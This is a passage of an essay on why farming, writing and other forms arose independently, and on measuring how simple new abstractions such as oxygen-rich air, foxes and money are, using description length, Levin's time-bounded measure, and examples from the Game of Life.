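People began farming separately in at least half a dozen places. They grew wheat and barley in the Middle East more than 10,000 years ago, rice and millet in China, squash and maize in Mexico, potatoes in the Andes, and taro and bananas in New Guinea. The Mexican farmers can't have inherited the idea from the Middle East, because their ancestors had reached the Americas before anyone farmed.

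Our species is about 300,000 years old, but all these beginnings fall within the last 12,000 years or so, close enough together to need explaining. In 2001, Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming, and that the air contained too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. If they are right, farming was likely once the climate became warm and stable, for people who already had language, tools and a good knowledge of plants, but it doesn't follow that farming was likely from the start.

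Writing has fewer independent origins. The clearest are Mesopotamia by about 3200 BC, China by about 1200 BC, and Mesoamerica in the first millennium BC. Scholars disagree about whether Egyptians invented writing themselves or borrowed the idea from Mesopotamia.

A new set of signs isn't proof that its creator invented writing independently. In the early nineteenth century, the Cherokee silversmith Sequoyah created a script of more than 80 signs for the syllables of his language. He couldn't read English, but he knew that English speakers could put words on paper. He copied the idea of writing but created his own signs, much as in Ruthenis's example of trees in paintings.

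A large society probably needs some way to keep records, but it can do without written words or a general medium of exchange. The Inca governed about ten million people without writing in the usual sense, keeping records on knotted cords called khipus. They also seem to have managed with little or no money, because the state collected labour instead. The Aztecs, who like the Inca had no contact with Europe or Asia, did use cacao beans as small change.

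### What convergence on one planet can show

All the peoples who invented farming were human, so their success shows only what humans tend to do. Farming of this kind, starting from a lifeless Earth, has a probability of

*P(humanlike species | lifeless Earth) × P(farming | humanlike species)*.

Half a dozen separate inventions suggest that the second factor is large, at least in a mild climate, but they provide no information about the first.

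Some ants, termites and beetles also grow fungus for food, though their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and did not farm. If "farming" means raising another species to eat, quite different animals can arrive at it, but all of these cases still start from animals.

Distant relatives can also share more than they appear to. Octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes separately, but both detect light with proteins from a family that their common ancestor already had. Suppose that on half of all planets with life, some early organism acquires such a protein, and eyes then become almost inevitable. On the other half, eyes never evolve. A biologist on a planet with eyes might count 50 separate origins and conclude that eyes were nearly certain to evolve. The true chance was about 50%, and the 50 origins count as only one observation because they all depended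 on the same early event.

The same problem is worst for the origin of life. Nobody can live on a planet where life failed to start, so we can learn very little about how likely life was to start from the fact that it started here.

Computer simulations provide some cases with no biological ancestors. Solé and colleagues discuss Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built, in which short programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites that could reproduce only by using other programs soon evolved, followed by programs that resisted them and by parasites of the parasites. A simulation from the 1950s had also filled up with parasites. The people who built these systems knew some biology and chose rules that rewarded copying, so the cases aren't fully independent of life on Earth, but Ray didn't write the parasites. Their evolution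 is evidence that we should expect the form "parasite" wherever things copy themselves and compete, and it is better evidence than another list of sabre-toothed mammals would be.

### What an observer of the lifeless universe could have forecast

An observer who understood physics and chemistry and knew roughly what the Earth was like before life, but had never seen an organism, would find temperature, orbits and the chemical elements as useful as we do. The observer could also make many forecasts about living things, as long as they were conditional.

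Anything on the planet that maintained and copied itself would have to take in usable energy and give off waste, most likely as heat. It would probably store its hereditary information in a chain of varied units, because a chain is much easier to copy and read than a sheet or a solid block, and many different sequences are about equally stable. Solé and colleagues cite people who made similar predictions. In 1927, the biologist Nikolai Koltsov concluded that heredity had to depend on giant double-stranded molecules, with each strand a template for a new one. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a machine able to build copies of itself needs instructions that it both follows to build the new machine and copies without interpreting. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

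These predictions are impressive, but both men already knew that organisms exist and that offspring resemble their parents. Their success suggests that some forms follow from the fact of heredity, not that heredity follows from chemistry. Successful forecasts are also easier to remember than failed ones. In 1957, Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed an elegant code that a cell could never start reading in the wrong place. It allowed at most 20 meaningful codons, which matched the number of amino acids. The code ruled out any codon made of one repeated letter, but four years later an experiment showed that UUU stands for phenylalanine.

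The codon table, the 42 teeth of a fox and the line of latitude between the United States and Canada all depend on accidents, such as where a molecule drifted or which mutation came first. Because of chaos, no embedded observer could have foreseen these accidents. Even the most likely forms, such as parasites, were no more certain than life itself, and nobody knows whether life was almost certain to arise on the early Earth or was a freak event.

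Fillings that nobody could have forecast carry more information about the past. *Synthesizing Standalone World Models Part 4* points out that many small details must line up for a particular high-level system to arise, so learning that it exists reveals a lot about those details. In a deterministic world, the amount of information equals the number of bits by which the outcome was contingent. A coin with Henry VIII's name on it is therefore strong evidence that something kept his elder brother off the throne, while the existence of coins in Tudor England is almost no evidence of that.

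## Whether the new abstractions are simple in the terms of the original system

How contingent an abstraction is doesn't determine how simple it is. A run of 1,000 heads from a fair coin, for example, is highly contingent but has a short description.

"Simple in the terms of the original system" could mean at least four things:

- A short program can produce the abstraction, given the laws of physics.
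- A program that is both short and fast can produce it.
- It has a short definition in the high-level variables that already described the original system, such as temperature and chemical composition.
- A learner could easily pick it up from data that existed before the subsystem acted.

Something can be simple in one of these ways but not another. For example, a short program can print a billion digits of π, but a learner who saw a stretch from the middle without knowing its source would probably take it for noise.

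### Finding one fox in the history of the universe

Suppose for now that the laws of physics are deterministic. A program that describes one particular fox could then consist of the laws, the starting state of the universe, an address that specifies where and when to look, and a rule for reading off the fox from the atoms at that address. This puts an upper limit on the fox's description length *K*:

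*K(fox) ≤ K(laws) + K(start) + K(address) + K(rule) + c*.

The constant *c* covers the few bits that join the parts. Someone who already has the laws can leave out the first term. The true description length may be lower, because a shorter program that works differently may exist.

The address of a single Planck-sized point in the history of the observable universe takes only about 820 bits. The observable universe is about 8.8 × 10²⁶ metres across, and the Planck length, the scale below which current theories of space stop working, is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. About 5.4 × 10⁶¹ Planck lengths therefore fit across the observable universe. Numbering them takes 206 bits, so three dimensions take 618. *The Observer World* (2026) calculates that another 203 bits can number every Planck time, the corresponding unit of time, since the Big Bang.

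A fox is much bigger than that, so an address to the nearest metre and second is enough, which takes only about 330 bits. If the whole universe were a billion times wider than the part we can see, the address would need about 90 more bits.

The laws and the starting state may also take little information to describe. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, uses 500 bits as a round figure for the laws. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996) that the universe shortly after the Big Bang was probably so uniform that very little information could describe it.

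The rule is harder to estimate. To print the fox's genome, it must specify what DNA looks like, so that the program can find a DNA molecule near the address and list its letters. Suppose this takes a few thousand bits. The genome has roughly 2.4 billion letters, so writing it out directly at 2 bits per letter takes about 5 billion bits. The program that runs through the whole history of the universe would be about a million times shorter.

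The long time before foxes evolved adds almost nothing to the description length. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) explains that if a system has a simple starting state and follows a simple law, describing a later state takes little more than giving the elapsed time. Yudkowsky gives the similar example of a program that simulates 10⁴⁴ competing organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its description length is no greater than that of the program that set up the competition. If someone made a few million random changes from outside, the description length would rise sharply, because a complete description would have to list them.

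### When the laws do not fix one history

A short program can print every 1,000-digit number in order, but most of those numbers take about 3,300 bits each to describe, which is more than the program itself takes. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky concludes that a planet like the Earth has a longer description than the universe that contains it.

If there is only one history, the difference is small, because adding only an address and a rule turns the program for the universe into a program for the Earth. But Yudkowsky has in mind the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. He estimates that finding the Earth among all these branches takes about as much information as listing the positions of its roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms.

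In an example from Tegmark, a physicist measures the spins of *n* silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down. A short program can describe the set of all 2ⁿ possible results, but a typical result takes *n* bits to describe. In the wider universe, chaos magnifies tiny quantum differences until the Earth forms a metre further north in one branch than in another. The full set of branches remains simple even though almost every branch in it is extremely complicated.

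In *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, Ćirković objects that physics can only deal with the information in one branch, because that is all any observer perceives. He seems right for present purposes. Foxes and coins belong to particular histories, so we have to count the bits that pick out a suitable history. We also have to count them if there is only one history and its quantum events are genuinely random.

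How many bits this takes depends on how contingent the thing is. If a program used the digits of π in place of the random outcomes, its simulated universe would almost certainly still contain stars and hydrogen, but not red foxes. To get something that appears in a fraction *p* of histories, the program could try one stream of digits after another until it found a history containing that thing. This would take about 1/*p* attempts, so the number of the successful attempt could be written in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is also the number of bits by which the thing was contingent. A general form is usually less contingent than the particular thing that fills it, so it usually takes fewer bits to specify.

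### Gliders and chess programs

Conway's Game of Life makes it easier to see what else a description has to contain. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Every other cell is dead at the next step. A cell has two possible states and from zero to eight live neighbours, which makes 18 cases, so 18 bits are enough to record the rule.

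A glider is a pattern of five live cells inside a three-by-three box. After four steps, the same pattern reappears one cell further along a diagonal. One of its shapes takes 9 bits to specify, and the rule generates the others. On an otherwise empty grid of a million by a million cells, someone who knows about gliders can predict everything one will do from its position, direction and stage in the four-step cycle. Specifying all three takes about 44 bits.

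In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, Ruthenis points out that a glider drifts across cells, so it is not a summary of any fixed set of them. This makes gliders awkward for theories that start from a fixed list of parts. But a glider's definition is still short, because the rule is the same everywhere, so one small pattern describes a glider anywhere on the grid.

Gliders can also be parts of larger machines. Enthusiasts have built clocks, logic gates and devices that generate the digits of π, as Wolfram describes in *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life*. Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) discusses a design for a self-copying computer that occupies about 10¹³ cells. On a screen with cells 1 millimetre wide, it would be about 3 kilometres across.

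Dennett imagines a machine like this playing chess against itself. Someone who realised what it was doing could predict its future by looking for a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. But they would first need a scheme specifying which arrangements of cells stood for which pieces and moves.

Programmers have written chess programs smaller than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits). You could describe the chess-playing pattern by combining one of these with a translator that turns any ordinary program into an arrangement of gliders and other parts. The description would be as long as the two together. Life's rule doesn't make the chess program any shorter, because counting live neighbours doesn't help specify how a knight moves.

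The same reasoning proves the invariance theorem, which is why description length depends so little on the choice of programming language. Let *A* and *B* be two languages that can express every possible computation. Then

*|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every object x*,

where *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*. To describe *x* in language *A*, write a translator for *B* and add the shortest program for *x* in *B*. The translator has the same length whatever *x* is. A second translator works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer one.

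People can build computers out of atoms, so the laws of physics can also express every computation, given enough matter. The translator is a set of instructions for building a computer. Anything with a short definition in an ordinary programming language therefore has a physical description that is longer by at most the length of those instructions.

Whether that difference matters depends on what you are measuring. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, consider two languages so different that the translators between them take up 12 gigabytes, far more than any practical translator they know of. The entropy of any physical object would still be the same in both languages to within 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, which is negligible for a glass of water. But 12 gigabytes is about 100 billion bits, far longer than any definition of money anyone would want to write.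 The theorem therefore can't show that money is simple in physical terms unless we know something about what the translator contains.

Inventing a language in which a single letter means "money" doesn't help either, because the translator would then have to include the definition. Dennett makes a similar point about pictures made of 900 black or white dots. You could send a picture by name instead of listing its dots, but a system with a name for every possible picture would need names up to 900 bits long. Ebtekar and Hutter suggest that the physical size of a computer's working parts limits how much can be built into a language, though they have not yet made this argument rigorous.

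### When running time counts

The program that simulates the universe to find one fox is short but would take extremely long to run. *Law without law* (2017) draws the same contrast for Tegmark's universe, whose program is very simple but requires an immense amount of computation.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes both costs. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define it essentially as

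*Kt(x) = the smallest possible value of (program length + log₂ of running time)*,

where the program must output *x*. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit. This is a natural exchange rate, because a program that needs a 100-bit password can either contain it, at a cost of 100 bits, or try all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, which also costs about 100 bits.

*Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out that Levin's measure is computable, unlike ordinary description length. You can never be sure you have found the shortest program that prints *x*, because a shorter one that is still running after a million years might eventually print it. With Levin's measure, once you have found a program that scores 1,000 bits, you can ignore every program that runs for more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

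*Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives a version of the upper limit for Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time. This term is small even for the whole universe. *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since it began. The base-2 logarithm of 10¹²⁰ is about 399, so the universe's entire running time adds fewer bits than its laws do.

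This assumes a quantum computer about as efficient as the universe. With the known general methods for simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer, the number of steps roughly doubles with each extra bit in the system. For 10⁹⁰ bits, the penalty would be about 10⁹⁰ bits, and writing out the fox's genome letter by letter would take far fewer bits.

An embedded agent couldn't simulate the universe even with the quantum computer, because an accurate simulation needs at least as many operations as the universe has performed, and the agent has only a small share of the universe's resources. Goldberg and colleagues also define a stricter measure that suits such an agent better, the length of the shortest program that produces *x* within a fixed number of steps. Under any limit the agent could meet, the program has to describe the fox without simulating the universe.

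Finzi and colleagues found an example of this trade-off in further experiments with rule 54. They compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that first worked out the rows in between. With limited computing power, the direct models did better and seemed to learn more and more about the patterns in the rows and how those patterns collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook the direct ones and needed much less information, probably because they had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. An observer with less computing power may therefore need a longer list of concepts to predict the same world.

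### Whether higher levels share information with the laws

In *Part 2*, Ruthenis argues that a higher level shares almost no information with the laws beneath it. For example, a device that adds two small numbers could be made of transistors, streams of water, a few functions in a programming language, or star systems that exchange asteroids. Almost any lower level that is flexible enough can support the same higher level, so you can't work out the laws of physics from knowing that a device adds, or learn what addition is by studying those laws.

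In *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions*, Abbott (2007) reaches a similar view from the Game of Life. No set of equations about cells can describe what a computer on the grid is computing unless the equations model a computer. Abbott also points out that Darwin and Wallace worked out natural selection without knowing about DNA.

Ebtekar and Hutter give a formula that makes the claim precise. The algorithmic mutual information between two objects is

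*I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)*,

where *K(x,y)* is the length of the shortest program that produces both. If describing the objects together saves nothing, they share no information. Apart from a small constant, two objects can't share more information than the simpler one contains. If the laws of physics really fit into 500 bits, nothing can share much more than 500 bits with them.

Ruthenis is surely right that the figure is close to zero for addition, because the shortest definition of addition doesn't mention physics. But it may be different for an individual fox's genome. If the laws and a simple starting state determine all of history, the shortest program for the genome probably contains the laws, so the genome shares nearly all 500 bits with them. If history is random, the genome may take millions or billions of bits to describe, and 500 is a negligible part of that.

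Physics also somewhat influences which higher levels occur. A fox's leg bones have to be strong enough for the Earth's gravity, and people rarely choose a form of money that rots. Ruthenis accepts that in practice you can learn about one level from another. If you learn that a world contains a democracy, for example, you can expect it to contain something like a population of agents, even though star systems throwing asteroids could in principle implement a democracy.

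His claim therefore holds best for general concepts such as addition and markets. Knowing the laws of the original system does little to shorten their definitions. To apply these definitions to atoms, you also need a translator.

### Whether histories with many levels are simpler

In a later part of the same series, Ruthenis also argues that whole histories are simpler when they have many levels of abstraction. Suppose that a history contains cells, organisms and markets, and that simple rules describe how each of them behaves. You could describe what happens at the higher levels and then add corrections for the details, instead of listing every atom at every moment. This saves bits wherever different parts of the world share information, as in the copying example. If simpler histories are also more likely, we should expect to find ourselves in one with many levels.

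The earlier objection that the laws and the starting state already fix everything applies here too. If they do, describing the higher levels can't make the program shorter. Ruthenis at first conceded this to a commenter. A history would then need only one simple moment, and everything afterwards could be chaos without making the program longer.

He then replied that nobody can specify the starting state exactly. If positions are real numbers, they have infinitely many digits, and a finite program can't produce those digits unless they follow some rule. In a chaotic system, forecasting further ahead takes more of these digits. In the solar system, errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 every five million years, so a forecast for 100 million years from now needs about 29 more binary digits than a forecast for next year. Ruthenis suggests that it may take fewer bits to specify these digits by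 describing the organisms or societies they eventually lead to.

Ebtekar and Hutter's work supports the first half of this reply. Their coarse-graining uses cells so small that it amounts to rounding each particle's position and momentum. Even if the exact laws are deterministic, the present cell doesn't determine the next one, which also depends on the digits that rounding removed. The rounded history is therefore effectively random. They assume that the probabilities of the next cell depend only on the present cell. Which real systems approximately meet this condition is an open problem.

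The reply answers the objection, because a short program for the laws and a rounded starting state no longer generates the whole history. But it doesn't show that organisms and markets let us describe the missing information in fewer bits. Ebtekar and Hutter state a result that suggests they usually don't. An outcome with probability *p* under the laws almost never has a description much shorter than log₂(1/*p*) bits, even for someone who knows the laws. The chance that it has one at least 20 bits shorter is less than about one in a million. So if our history is a typical product of its laws, a description in terms of organisms and markets can't be noticeably shorter than one based on the probabilities the laws already provide.

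Ruthenis could respond that simple histories are more likely than the laws alone imply, but this is a further assumption. It would also seem to favour a universe of one perfect, motionless crystal over a universe with markets.

His argument works much better for observers with limited computing power. Nobody can start from atoms and calculate the probability that the price of wheat will rise. For an economist, a description in terms of farmers, harvests and traders is far shorter than any other usable description.

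### Oxygen-rich air, foxes and money

Three of the new abstractions give different answers:

| Meaning of "simple" | Oxygen-rich air | Fox | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | Yes | Only if the laws and a simple start fix history | Yes, for money in general |
| Short and fast program | Yes | For a test, but not for all the traits | Probably not, starting from atoms |
| Short definition in the old variables | Yes | For a test, but not for all the traits | No |
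| Easy to learn from earlier data | Mostly | No | No |

Oxygen-rich air is simple in nearly every way. It means roughly "air in which about a fifth of the molecules are pairs of oxygen atoms", which a program can check by counting molecules. Elements and concentrations were already good abstractions before there was life. Oxygen made up nearly half the weight of the planet's rocks, and sunlight produced traces of the gas in the air. A chemist with data from that time could have worked out what a large amount of the gas would do to iron. The chemist could not have told from the data that the air would fill with oxygen, but would have needed no new concept to describe the result, because life had changed the value of a variable that already existed.

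The old variables are much less useful for identifying a fox. A fox and a wolf have almost the same temperature and contain the same elements in similar proportions. But their DNA differs, and biologists can identify most animal species from a stretch of about 650 letters in one gene. Encoding those letters takes about 1,300 bits, and a chemist could define DNA in terms of atoms and bonds with perhaps a few thousand more. So there is a fairly short and fast test for fox tissue, even in the terms of the original system.

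The test leaves out most of what makes "fox" a useful abstraction, because the 650 letters don't specify a fox's teeth, pupils or other traits. A full account would need much of the genome and a good deal of biology. Before life existed, no data favoured this sequence over any other of the 4⁶⁵⁰ possible sequences of the same length.

Money has no such test, as India's cancelled banknotes showed. We can define money briefly as something people accept in exchange because they expect others to accept it too, but only if we already have the concepts "people", "exchange" and "expect". To apply this definition to a list of atoms, a program needs a translator that can recognise an expectation in a brain. The same expectation could exist in a brain with quite different wiring, or in no brain at all, so a list of examples would never be complete.

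With unlimited computing power, the program could identify money without a theory of expectations. It could contain the address of someone who uses money, simulate her as various objects appeared in front of her, and record which ones she would accept as payment. It would still need a rule for presenting the objects and interpreting her answers. An embedded agent can't run this program. People can recognise money within a second, but they use a brain with around 100 trillion connections and years of experience, which is not a short program.

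Data from a lifeless planet contain no examples of money either, but it may be possible to work out the general idea without them. Yudkowsky argues that looking at the stars helps you find out where in the universe you are, but that with enough computing power you could learn the same mathematics with your eyes closed. It is close to a mathematical fact that agents who want different things would benefit from a widely accepted token when they trade. A sufficiently powerful reasoner with no data about life could therefore have discovered what money is. But it could not have told which 650 letters would one day identify a fox, unless the laws and the starting state fixed the whole of history.
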